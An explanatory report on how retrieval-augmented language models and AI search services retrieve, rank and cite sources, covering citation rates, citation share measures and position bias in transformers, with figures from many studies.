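# Citation windows in retrieval-augmented language models: why a few retrieved sources dominate the answer

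## How a language model answers from retrieved sources

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which a system first fetches relevant documents and a large language model then writes an answer from them. Chatbots that search the web work this way, as do the AI summaries that some search engines place above their results. Without retrieval, a language model can draw only on its training data, and it tends to fill gaps by making up plausible information. Fetched documents supply newer information, and citations let the reader check it.

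The term "retrieval-augmented generation" dates from 2020, when a group led by Patrick Lewis at Facebook AI Research joined a text generator to a retriever that searched Wikipedia. In 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT gave a version of GPT-3 a text-only browser and trained it on human demonstrations to search, open pages and support its answers with references. Today's systems descend from both and may gather dozens of pages for a single question, but the answer usually cites only a handful. If one of the cited pages is wrong, the answer may be wrong too.

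### From the question to the prompt

TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs an unusually well-documented public evaluation of RAG systems. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the evaluation's 105 questions as a running example. The question asks how sport affects society, with a focus on athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of different sports.

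Much of the work happens before anyone asks a question. In *Ragnarök*, Pradeep, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) prepared the evaluation's collection of about 11 million web documents. They divided each document into ten-sentence segments, starting a new one every five sentences, which produced 113.5 million overlapping segments of roughly 500 to 1,000 characters. The system therefore ranks and cites segments rather than whole documents, so one long page can be a candidate many times.

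The retriever has to search all of those segments quickly, so it relies on comparisons that take little compute. The organisers' baseline used two retrievers. SPLADE-v3 compares weighted terms. Arctic-Embed-L turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and finds the segments whose vectors are closest to the question's. Each retriever returned its top 1,000 segments, and a method called reciprocal rank fusion merged the two lists. In each list, a segment scores one divided by the sum of its rank and a constant, and its total score determines its place in the merged list. A segment near the top of both lists therefore places above one that only one retriever ranked highly. A reranker, a slower model that reads the question alongside the candidate texts, then reordered the top 1,000 candidates, and the best 100 went on to the next stage.

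That last step is the top-k cut, where k is the number of texts that survive. The language model never receives anything below it. The organisers kept 100 segments, while Pradeep and colleagues kept 20 in their 2024 baseline. Passing on everything would be slow and expensive, and it can also make answers worse. *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (Leto, Bhati and colleagues, 2024) gave a small open model, Mistral 7B, ambiguous factual questions and measured what share of the expected short answers appeared in its output. The share was 27% without documents, 42% with ten documents from the better of two retrievers, and 36% with a hundred, although the hundred contained far more of the documents known to hold the answer. Newer models can take in much more text, so the best k has probably changed. A tight cut can also remove the documents that hold the answer. In the same study, these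 typically ranked between seventh and thirteenth in the retriever's list, so a cut at five would have lost them.

A program then assembles the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. Leto and colleagues put the instructions first, then the documents, each with a number, a title and its text, and the question last. Other designs arrange these parts differently. This kind of prompt leaves out the retriever's scores, so only the documents' order and numbers reflect the ranking.

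### How the citations get there

Standard RAG needs an added mechanism to show which source each statement came from, according to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers by Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025). The simplest mechanism is an instruction in the prompt. Leto and colleagues instructed the model to cite one to three documents in each sentence and, where several documents supported a sentence, to cite only "a minimum sufficient subset". A model may therefore cite few sources partly because its prompt asked it to.

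The model generates citation markers piece by piece, like the rest of its text, and software then matches each number to a document. Commercial systems give developers the citations in a more structured form. Google's documentation for its Gemini models describes annotations that link a stretch of the answer, identified by its first and last character, to a web address. In the documentation's sample answer about the 2024 European football championship, the sentence giving the result of the final links to Al Jazeera, and the next sentence, on Spain's record number of titles, links to UEFA.

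Qwen3 32B's sample answer to the sports question has thirteen sentences. Nine end in a citation marker, and together the markers refer to seven different segments. The other four have no citation, so the evaluation counts them as unsupported, including one with specific claims about Black women in field hockey and golf. Assessors compare each cited sentence with its segment and record full, partial or no support, because nothing in the pipeline guarantees that the segment contains the sentence's claims.

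### When the model does the searching

In the process described so far, each step runs once, in a fixed order, and the language model comes last. A search agent is instead a language model that runs its own searches, chooses which results to open and then answers. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied such agents using 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with controlled runs on the same companies' models.

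The agent first decides whether to search, and models differ widely in how often they do. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The agent then turns the user's request into queries. Almost all of these had fewer than 10 to 15 terms, whereas nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20. The median number of queries per prompt ranged from two on Claude to four on Grok. Some platforms sent several queries at once, while Claude's chatbot sent them one after another. Over successive rounds, the queries added details such as dates, places and names, and took more of their new terms from earlier results, so a page found in the first search can influence the queries in the second.

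A search usually returns much less than the full text of each page. *EcoGEO* (2026) describes an experimental agent that receives a title, a link and a snippet of at most 150 characters, about one sentence, for each result. Each search returns nine results, and the agent is instructed to run two to five searches and read two to five pages before giving its final answer. It may therefore see 18 to 45 results, some perhaps repeated, and open only a few. According to OpenAI's *Web search* guide, the company's reasoning models can similarly search, open a page and find something within a page.

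According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* guide, the basic version of the company's tool loads every search result into the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. Newer versions let Claude write and run code that discards irrelevant material before it reaches the context window. In an agent, then, the language model does some of the selecting that a reranker does in the fixed pipeline, and it may have only a title and a sentence to judge by.

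### Returned, read, influential, cited

The sources an answer "used" can mean the pages that the search returned, the pages whose text reached the model, the pages that changed the answer, or the pages that the answer cites. In this report, *citation window* means the small group of retrieved sources that an answer cites or quotes. The term is not standard, and it is unrelated to the context window, which is a limit on the model's input.

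The first two sets differ because of the top-k cut, the agent's choice of what to open, and filtering. A page that the agent never opened may still have contributed a sentence through its search snippet. Developers can often see the gap between what was consulted and what was cited. OpenAI offers a "sources" field that lists every address the model consulted, and notes that it is often longer than the list of inline citations. Amani and colleagues define the *citation rate* as the share of returned results that the answer cites, and found rates from about 2% to 34% across the four chatbots. On some platforms, up to about 5% of the cited addresses were not in the search results, and the model had presumably produced them from memory.

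The pages that change the answer are much harder to identify, because no log records them. A page has causal influence to the extent that removing it or altering its text would change the answer. Measuring this requires running the system again, as experiments on cited sources have begun to do.

The pages a system cites may not be the ones that influenced its answer. Some systems write the answer first and then look for sources to support it. Schreieder and colleagues call this post-generation attribution and found it in 18% of the approaches that draw on external evidence. A page that the system fetches after writing a sentence cannot have influenced that sentence. In ordinary RAG, a model can also state a fact it learned in training and cite a convenient page for it.

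A page can also influence an answer without being cited. It may have supplied a name that the agent used in its next query, or shaped the answer's slant while the answer cited another page for the facts. Amani and colleagues broke answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok into single claims and found that between 14% and 53% of the claims were supported by search results the answer didn't cite, but not by any page it did cite. This suggests that uncited pages influence answers but doesn't prove it, since the model could have known those things anyway. Duplicates also make a page's influence harder to measure, because if two pages carry the same fact, removing either one may not change the answer, although removing both would.

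### Rank and prompt position

A source's *rank* is its place in the list that the search system returns, with rank 1 the highest. Its *prompt position* is where its text appears in the model's input. A simple pipeline pastes the documents into the prompt in ranked order, so the two match, but a developer can reverse or shuffle the list without changing the search. Leto and colleagues placed the top-ranked document furthest from the question, which came at the end of the prompt.

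When a search agent gathers the sources, a source's search rank is even less closely related to its position in the prompt. Each query produces its own list of results, so a single answer may have three or four sources that ranked first. The full texts enter the prompt in the order the agent opens them, so the fourth result may be the first page the model reads in full, or the only one.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, show why it matters whether a study varies search rank or prompt position. They built small fictional worlds with known answers and gave ten models three tool calls and a results page of three documents, one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. Listing the misleading document above the correct one, without changing the documents themselves, raised the rate at which models adopted the wrong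 answer by 8 to 66 percentage points in the nine models where the effect was detectable. When the researchers instead put all the evidence into the prompt in full and changed which document came first, they detected no effect in nine of the ten models. The comparison is loose because the second set-up also removed the need to open documents and shuffled the remaining texts, but it suggests that an effect of rank on an agent need not come from prompt position.

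The order of search results seems to have affected Claude Opus 5 largely by changing which documents it read. When the misleading document was listed first, Opus 5 opened the correct one in only 58 of 200 trials. It never adopted the wrong answer in those 58 trials, but it did in 43% of the others. MiniMax M2.5 opened the correct document in 181 of 200 trials and still adopted the wrong answer in 66% of those 181. Because the models chose which documents to open, these results don't cleanly isolate the effect of opening them.

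### Three routes to influence

The top-ranked source can dominate an answer for at least three possible reasons. Suppose the top-ranked segment for the sports question is about the pay of college athletes, and the answer relies heavily on it.

The segment may matter simply because it got into the prompt. If the reranker had ranked it 101st, the model would have written its answer without it. Leto and colleagues found that answers were correct much more often when the prompt included at least one document known to contain the answer than when it included none. Part of that gap could arise because questions that are easy to search for are also easy to answer, but performance also fell when they replaced some of those documents with near misses.

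A top-ranked passage may instead influence the answer because of its content. Rerankers give higher scores to passages that address the question directly and cover much of it, and a language model is likely to use the same passages. Such a passage would shape the answer even from the middle of the list, so its rank would predict its influence without causing it.

The remaining possibility is that the segment matters because it was listed early. This is position bias in the strict sense, a change in the output caused by the order of the sources rather than their content.

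Separate experiments can distinguish the effects of a text's admission to the prompt, its persuasive content and its place in the order. To test admission, a researcher removes the text and compares the answers. To test content, the researcher puts a different text in the same slot, such as the one from rank 10. To test order, the researcher rearranges the same texts. Records of ordinary use cannot separate these effects, because the top source has usually been admitted, well chosen and listed first. The distinction matters in practice because shuffling the documents would reduce the effect of early listing, but not the influence of a false page that reads like the best answer to the question.

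### Measuring a source's share of the answer

The citation rate treats all cited pages alike, whether a page supports one clause or half the text. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, proposed a finer measure. Their subject was generative engine optimisation, the practice of rewriting web pages so that AI answers feature them more prominently, and they needed a number for prominence. They called it position-adjusted word count; *citation share* is a plainer name. For a source *c* in an answer *r* the formula is

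$$\text{score}(c, r) = \frac{\sum_{s \in S_c} |s| \cdot e^{-\text{pos}(s)/|S|}}{\sum_{s \in S_r} |s|}$$

S_c is the set of sentences that cite the source, S_r is the set of all sentences in the answer, |s| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(s) is the sentence's place in the answer, and |S| is the number of sentences. The later a sentence comes, the more its word count is reduced. If a sentence cites several sources, each gets an equal share of its words. Because the denominator is the unreduced word total, the scores do not add up to 1, so Aggarwal and colleagues multiply all the scores in an answer by a constant that makes them add up to 1.

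Take an answer of three sentences, with 20, 15 and 25 words, that cite A, B and A.

| Sentence | Source | Words | Weight | Weighted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 0.717 | 14.3 |
| 2 | B | 15 | 0.513 | 7.7 |
| 3 | A | 25 | 0.368 | 9.2 |

Source A has 23.5 of the 31.2 weighted words, or about 75%, and source B has the other 7.7, or about 25%. A plain word count gives the same split, 45 words to 15, because B's sentence is in the middle of the answer. If that sentence came first, B's share would rise to 36%, and if it came last, B's share would fall to 17%. However long the answer is, the last sentence keeps at least 37% of the first sentence's weight.

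After rescaling, the shares add up to 100% even when much of an answer has no source, because the calculation leaves out sentences that cite nothing. In the sports example, the four unmarked sentences would affect the final shares only by pushing later sentences further down.

*Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) still uses the measure as its primary objective metric. "Position" in the measure's name means the sentence's place in the finished answer, not the source's rank or its place in the prompt. Aggarwal and colleagues chose the decaying weight because readers are more likely to see what comes first, citing studies of how clicks decline down a page of search results. The formula therefore estimates how visible a source is to a reader, not how much the answer depends on it. If B's fifteen words contain the one figure that decides the question, removing B could reverse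 the answer, but B's share would still be 25%.

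## How many pages AI search systems retrieve and how few they cite

Amani and colleagues gathered their 171,264 conversations by asking users to request their chat histories, which European data protection law entitles them to do, and donate them. The exported files list the searches a chatbot ran, the results it received and the pages it cited. Most of the evidence comes from ChatGPT, which used web search in 42,273 answers, compared with 3,004 for Grok, 1,730 for DeepSeek and 1,696 for Claude.

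| Chatbot | Searches per prompt | Results per search | Results per answer | Pages cited per answer | Citation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 14.1 | 28.4 | 4.0 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 1.8 | 9.2 | 16.6 | 3.5 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 4.6 | 9.0 | 40.7 | 0.7 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 5.5 | 14.4 | 4.9 | 34.1% |

The columns for searches per prompt and results per search cover only answers whose export recorded the queries, which is a little over a third of ChatGPT's answers. Those answers averaged 43.2 results, compared with 28.4 for all ChatGPT answers. The citation rate pools all of a chatbot's answers, so answers with more results have more weight. It counts only cited pages that appeared in the search results, which for ChatGPT were 159,580 of the 168,510 pages it cited.

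For the controlled runs, the researchers used the companies' APIs to send the models 1,000 opening messages from ChatGPT users. GPT-5.3-chat cited 10.6% of the results it received, Grok-4.3 cited 25.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited 39.7%. There is no figure for DeepSeek. The models searched for different subsets of the messages, but their citation rates ranked in the same order on the roughly 130 messages for which all of them searched. Grok's rate was only 1.8% in the donated data, and the app, the older models or the export format could each explain the difference.

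### More pages found, few more cited

The number of citations grows much more slowly than the number of pages gathered. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, captured the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser while it answers. GPT-5.3 Instant ran about one query per answer, gathered 19 pages and cited 5.6. GPT-5.4 Thinking ran nearly 12 queries, gathered 74 pages and cited 7.8. The comparison is loose because the Thinking model answered a smaller set of questions. The citation counts also run high because they include supporting pages attached to a cited reference, even when the reader never sees those pages listed separately.

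Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, found a similar gap when they asked GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, 651 questions about US home internet. The model consulted 26 pages per question and cited three. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) reports that each extra page a system reads raises the expected number of uncited pages by 13%, while longer answers leave fewer pages uncited. The gap may arise because an answer of a dozen sentences has room for a limited number of citations, however many pages the search finds.

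A citation rate can therefore fall even if the number of citations doesn't. In the donated ChatGPT data, GPT-4o cited 17.5% of its results and the later GPT-5.2 cited 7.8%. But Amani and colleagues found that the number of citations per answer stayed fairly steady over time, while the number of results varied widely.

All of these rates are accurate only if the log lists what the search returned. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), whose company sells measurements of AI search visibility, checked this on several services in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*. In data scraped from ChatGPT's consumer site, only 5 of the 604 addresses that the answers credited appeared among the 1,481 addresses in a field named "search_results". In data from the developer interfaces of Perplexity and Gemini, the answers credited every page in the supposed list of candidates. The citation rate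 would be below 1% on ChatGPT and 100% on the other two, and none of these figures would describe how a model selects from its results. The OpenAI developer interface that Chen and Koudas used doesn't have this problem, since its lists contained all 22,315 addresses that the model cited.

### Claims that only uncited pages support

An answer might draw on 28 results and cite four. A claim-by-claim check by Amani and colleagues suggests that the cited pages often don't account for everything in such an answer. They used a language model to compare each claim first with the citation next to it, then with the other cited pages, and then with the uncited results. The adjacent citation supported 30% to 46% of claims, and at least 15% to 20% had no support in any page. Between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in uncited results, a range that covers both the donated conversations and the controlled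 runs.

The order of the checks favours the cited pages, because a claim supported by both a cited and an uncited page counted towards the cited one. A reader who opened every citation would often fail to find part of the answer, and an audit of only the cited pages could miss the origin of an error. Claims that only uncited pages supported were not obviously less accurate. ChatGPT's claims of this kind scored 3.33 on a five-point scale of factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported and 2.84 for claims without any support.

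The exact percentages are uncertain. Three people labelled 30 examples as a check, and the model's labels agreed with the majority's in 93% of them. The three people agreed with one another 78% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even when a page matches, the model may not have used it.

### Why the sources differ from the user's own results page

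In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared six AI search services with Google and Bing using 55,936 queries, made up of trending keywords, related questions and controversial questions. The AI services cited an average of 4.3 web addresses per answer, while the traditional engines listed an average of 10.3 on the first page of ordinary results.

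Of all the domains in the data, 37% appeared only in AI answers, 25% only on Google or Bing, and 38% in both. So about half of the domains that the AI services cited never appeared on the first page of Google or Bing for any of the queries. The overlap was smaller within single queries, where ChatGPT's citations covered about 12% of the domains that Google showed and Perplexity's covered about 41%. The overlap is limited partly because an answer that cites three or four domains can't cover much more than half of the seven or so on a page of results.

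Zhang and colleagues recorded the positions on traditional results pages of domains that also appeared in AI answers. First place accounted for 23.27% of these positions in Bing and 14.53% in Google. With about ten results on a page, an even spread would put roughly 10% in first place, so the tilt towards the first result is clear in Bing and modest in Google. These percentages exclude cited domains missing from the results page, so they don't measure the share of top results that AI services cite or the share of all their citations that go to top results.

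Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sources differ because AI services break a question into several queries of their own. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 Instant searched for the user's exact words in only 5.5% of runs and that the other three models never did. When the question was in Chinese, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 searched only in English in more than two thirds of runs. The model that Chen and Koudas tested kept 43% of the question's words and added a brand that the user hadn't mentioned to 28% of its queries.

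Suppose a user asks which internet provider is the most reliable, and the model searches for one company's name together with "outages" and the current year. A page about that company's outages may rank first for the model's query. But it may not appear on the results page that the user would see for the original question, because it covers only one company and is too narrow to answer that question.

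Query rewriting explains only part of the difference between the pages an AI system retrieves and Google's ordinary results. Chen and Koudas ran the model's own rewritten queries through Google and Bing, and 97% of the pages that the model had retrieved were missing from Google's top 50. The searches were close enough in time and place to rule those out as causes. About half of the pages came from websites that did appear in Google's top 50, which suggests that OpenAI's search picks different pages, often from the same sites. Even for Google's own AI Overviews, *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that more than 40% of the links were outside the top 100 ordinary results. Google rank is therefore a poor proxy for a page's rank in the results an AI system received.

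### A few domains take many of the citations

Even within one answer, citations are spread unevenly across sources. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) examined DeepSeek and Tencent's Yuanbao, which mark their citations in the text. The first source to appear received 25.5% of an answer's citation marks on average, while 39.3% of the listed sources never appeared in the text. The sum of the squared shares, a standard index of concentration, was 0.242, about what four equally cited sources would produce.

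Researchers usually measure how concentrated citations are across many answers with the Gini index, which is 0 when all domains receive the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single domain receives them all. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) put 32 German-language questions about Swiss consumer markets to four AI services over about eight weeks and found an average of 0.715, ranging from 0.671 for Perplexity to 0.782 for Google's AI Mode. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), which pooled four services, found 0.68. Both values depend on the questions, because asking the same few questions every day concentrates citations on the sites that answer them.

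Zhang and colleagues found lower Gini values for all six AI services than for Google and Bing, so a high value doesn't show that AI search is more concentrated than ordinary search. The difference was statistically clear only for Gemini and Grok against both engines and for ChatGPT against Google. *From Stochastic to Stable* (Sielinski, 2026) cites their study for the opposite result, but in its own data, across 30 combinations of service and topic, a few domains did receive a large share of the citations and most appeared only sporadically.

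Some of this concentration exists before the model chooses what to cite. In the donated conversations, ten domains supplied 21.3% of the results ChatGPT received and 32.3% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube dominated both sets of results but were absent from Claude's. Amani and colleagues found that the most-cited domains were largely the ones returned most often, so a model that chose among its results at random would still favour the same sites.

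### The same question brings different sources

The cited pages change considerably when a user repeats a question. Researchers measure this with the Jaccard index, which is the number of pages cited in both answers divided by the number of distinct pages cited in either. If two answers cite four pages each and share two, the index is 2/6, or 0.33.

Schulte and colleagues found a similar result when they repeated a question within 24 hours, with the index averaging 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the market. The range was almost the same for answers from consecutive days, 0.34 to 0.42, so changes on the web explain little of the variation. The index was 0.23 for ChatGPT, 0.28 for Perplexity and 0.51 for Gemini. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, compared cited domains instead and found about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. Gemini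 is the most stable service in one study and the least stable in the other, so any ranking of services by stability is doubtful. Google's AI Overviews seem more stable than ChatGPT. Mehri and colleagues found that two identical requests on one day shared about two thirds of their cited addresses, equivalent to an index of about 0.5 for lists of equal length.

Much of the variation arises during the search. In Chen and Koudas's experiments, the queries the model wrote for the same question on the same day overlapped by only 2.7%, and the pages it cited overlapped by 15%. Jiang and colleagues ran each question 20 times and found that 41% to 45% of the pages ChatGPT gathered appeared in just one run, while 8% to 9% appeared in at least 14.

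When Chen and Koudas counted each page's citations separately on odd and even days over three months, the two counts correlated at 0.82. A page seems to have a fairly steady chance of being cited in the short run, but a few answers reveal little about that chance. If a page's chance of citation is *p*, it goes uncited in three independent answers with probability (1 − *p*)³, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches 0.63. A page missing from three answers in a row could therefore still appear in more than half of all answers. The chances also drift, and after ten weeks little of the original citation pattern remained for ChatGPT.

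### Citation rates by rank

Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's small model cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first in its own search results, 12.2% of those at ranks 6 to 10 and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. Jiang and colleagues found a much weaker relationship between rank and citation on the ChatGPT website. They measured how often a cited page ranked above an uncited one in the same run, where guessing would give 50%. The results were 56% for GPT-5.3 and 62% for GPT-5.5, and the models still cited about a fifth of the pages beyond position 15. The studies used different models and questions, and the broader definition of a citation used for the website probably makes the relationship look weaker, so neither result describes AI search in general.

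Even the steep curve could reflect relevance, order or both, and statistical controls don't settle which. Chen and Koudas found that rank alone accounted for 26.8% of the model's choice of citations, on a common measure of fit, and that adding page features and the match to the queries raised this only to 32.5%. Rank already reflects the search system's assessment of the content, including signals that the researchers couldn't observe, so the small increase doesn't show that content hardly matters. Pages that several searches returned also had 10.8 times the odds of citation, and such pages may be more relevant, more prominent in the model's input, or both. When Chen and Koudas showed the model the same pages in different orders, they found that order explained part of ChatGPT's curve.

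## How a passage's rank and place in the prompt affect the answer

Reordering the same pages can change an answer because of how language models process text. Most of them are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It updates these lists in layers, often several dozen. Within each layer, a step called attention lets each token take in information from other tokens, weighting some more than others. The model predicts the next token from the last token's list, so a document affects the answer only if its information reaches that list.

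### Why order matters in a transformer

In the models behind chatbots, each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens, a restriction called the causal mask. The model therefore represents the same documents differently when their order changes. In *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), ten models answered questions using one passage that contained the answer and four similar passages that didn't. They scored about 15 points higher, on a 100-point measure of word overlap with the correct answer, when the passages came before the question than when they came after it. If the question comes first, the model processes it without any information about the passages.

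The mask also favours the start of the prompt. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain why by following information from layer to layer. If every token in a four-token prompt averages evenly over itself and the tokens before it, each token contributes 25% of the information at the last token after one layer. In the second layer, the last token averages over the same four tokens again, but half of the second token's information now comes from the first token, as does a third of the third token's. The first token's share of the information at the last token therefore rises to 52%, while the last token's own share falls to 6%, and further layers increase the imbalance.

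Residual connections counteract this effect by adding each layer's output to the numbers a token already had, so part of the token's information stays where it was. The bottom row of the table gives the shares if each layer keeps half of a token's existing information.

| Share of the information at the last token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
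| Two layers, attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers with residual connections | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

The bottom row is roughly U-shaped, with most influence at the two ends. But the residual connection strengthens only the very last token, which in many RAG prompts belongs to the question rather than a document. An advantage for the last documents must have another cause, and a likely one is position encoding, which marks each token's position. Common versions give more weight to nearby tokens, which would favor the last document because it is nearest to the end.

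Herasimchyk and colleagues tested the theory on ten trained models and three collections of text. They measured how much a small change to each input token would alter the predicted next word, and compared the resulting profile with the theory's prediction. The predicted influence had to shift by an average of 9% of the prompt's length to match the measured profile, compared with 62% for an earlier theory that left out residual connections. The theory describes influence on the next word, not the accuracy of answers, so it makes a U-shaped accuracy curve plausible but doesn't predict how deep the dip will be.

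Part of the pattern exists before training. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) found a U-shaped profile in a 24-layer network with random weights, and removing the network's position encoding made almost no difference. This is consistent with the role that Herasimchyk and colleagues give to position encoding, because the encoding in this network rotates the numbers that attention compares, and rotating random numbers leaves them random. The encoding can therefore have an effect only after training. The trained version of the network kept the U shape and added spikes of influence at the boundaries between documents.

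Training can also teach a model to trust some places more than others. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, worked out what an ideal model would learn from examples in which one document holds the answer and the rest are distractors, meaning documents that don't. Its belief that the document in place *j* holds the answer would be

$$\log r_j = \log \pi(j) + \log \frac{F_1(x_j)}{F_{0,j}(x_j)} + c$$

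Here r_j is the probability that the model gives to document x_j, and π(j) is how often the answer was in place *j* during training. F₁ is the probability of finding a text like x_j as the answer document, F₀,ⱼ is the probability of finding it as a distractor in place *j*, and c is the same for every place. If the training examples list distractors in retrieval order, the most convincing ones come first. For a promising text, F₁ might then be four times F₀,ⱼ in a late place but only twice F₀,ⱼ in first place. If the answer was in both places equally often during training, the model would learn to give the late document twice the probability of an equally promising one in first place.

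Experiments with Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, matched this prediction. Before additional training, it answered 62.8% of questions correctly when the right document came first among 20 and 63.5% when it came last. Training on examples in retrieval order changed these figures to 53.3% and 67.5%. Training on the same questions with the documents shuffled gave 62.2% and 65.3%. Ma and colleagues then used about 2,300 shuffled examples to train the model to repeat the answer it gave when it had only the right document. On a separate set of test questions, accuracy with the right document in the worst position rose from 46.7% to 55.1%. Position bias therefore comes partly from the training data, and developers can reduce it without redesigning the model.

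The effect of a document's position varies with the model's architecture. State-space models carry forward a running summary of the text instead of letting each token attend to all earlier ones. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) tested the right document in ten positions for 800 questions. A transformer was 5.2 percentage points more accurate with the document at the start than in the middle, while two state-space models of similar size had no such advantage. All three were more accurate with the document at the end, by 7.5 to 10.5 points. This fits the idea that attention under a causal mask favours early text, although the models also differed in depth and position encoding.

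The wording and layout of the prompt mattered about as much. In smaller tests by Behera and colleagues, a different template cut the transformer's advantage at the start from 7.0 points to 0.5. Repeating the question before and after the documents gave a state-space model a 10.3-point advantage at the start, where it previously had none. Position bias therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a developer who changes the template may need to measure it again.

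### Lost in the middle, and how newer models differ

The best-known evidence of position bias comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Liu, Lin and colleagues. They took 2,655 real Google queries with known answers in Wikipedia and combined a paragraph containing each answer with 9, 19 or 29 distractors, the passages a retriever judged most relevant among those without the answer. They then moved the answer paragraph through the list and counted a response as correct if it contained any accepted answer. The table gives the accuracy with 20 documents and, for comparison, with no documents and with only the answer paragraph.

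| Model | No documents | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Right document only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 88.3% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 83.4% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 81.9% |

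GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points when the right document moved from first place to tenth, leaving it lower than with no documents at all. LongChat-13B's accuracy also depended heavily on position, with a gap of 16 points between its best and worst places. Accuracy varied much less with position for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, and the presence of wrong documents lowered it far more than the position of the right one did. Claude-1.3's best and worst places differed by only 4.2 points, but the 19 wrong documents lowered its accuracy by at least 16 points wherever the right document was.

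Liu and colleagues also tested whether the U shape arose because models had learned that search results come in order of relevance. They shuffled the distractors and stated in the prompt that the order was random, but the U shape remained, though slightly flatter. It also appeared in MPT-30B before instruction tuning, so instruction tuning can't be the only cause.

The effect of a passage's position has not been the same in all later models. *HELMET* (2024) tested models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that they mostly favoured text near the end. With long inputs, they often did better when the answer was in the middle than at the start.

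The differences are small in large, recent text models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-document design with 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the accuracy gap between the best and worst places was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, but only 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Some gaps were larger in other languages, such as 9.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B in Spanish and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. The two DeepSeek models' accuracy varied less across places when they reasoned at length before answering.

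Li and colleagues chose the distractors at random, which made the right document easier to recognise than in the 2023 experiment. That probably explains part of the improvement but not all, because the 2023 models still had trouble using documents in the middle of the prompt when Liu and colleagues gave them random distractors. Xiao and Yu's tests with small fictional worlds also suggest that models have improved, since order had no detectable effect on nine of ten models when the prompt contained all the evidence.

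Reasoning seems to help partly because it makes a model compare its documents. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In 38% of them, the version without reasoning failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in another 28% it failed to pick out the most relevant one.

Questions about images are an exception to the improvement. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested models that answer such questions from retrieved text. In all six combinations of model and test, accuracy was 16 to 26 points higher when the right passage came first than when it came last. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.2% with the passage first, 32.3% in the middle and 28.6% last. The gap was smaller for a larger model. When the larger model took its answer from a wrong passage, that passage typically ranked first or second in the retriever's list, so the passage's resemblance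 to a good answer may have mattered as well as its position in the prompt.

### Shuffling what a retriever really finds

Experiments that move one correct document among distractors change only its position, but real search results are rarely so simple. They may contain several useful passages or none, and some of the other passages may be seriously misleading. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) compares the two situations using questions from three standard collections and four open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

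In a first test, with passages arranged by hand, Qwen 2.5 7B received one useful passage and four that were unlikely to mislead. It answered correctly 80.8% of the time when the useful passage came first, 79.0% when it came second and 82.7% when it came last. Replacing one of the other four with a highly misleading passage lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average, more than any change in the useful passage's position did.

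Misleading passages also had more effect at the beginning or end of the prompt, the same positions where useful passages helped more. In prompts that contained no useful passage, the model should have declined to answer. The probability that it answered anyway was 36% to 44% with the misleading passage at the beginning or end, and 28% to 34% with it in the middle.

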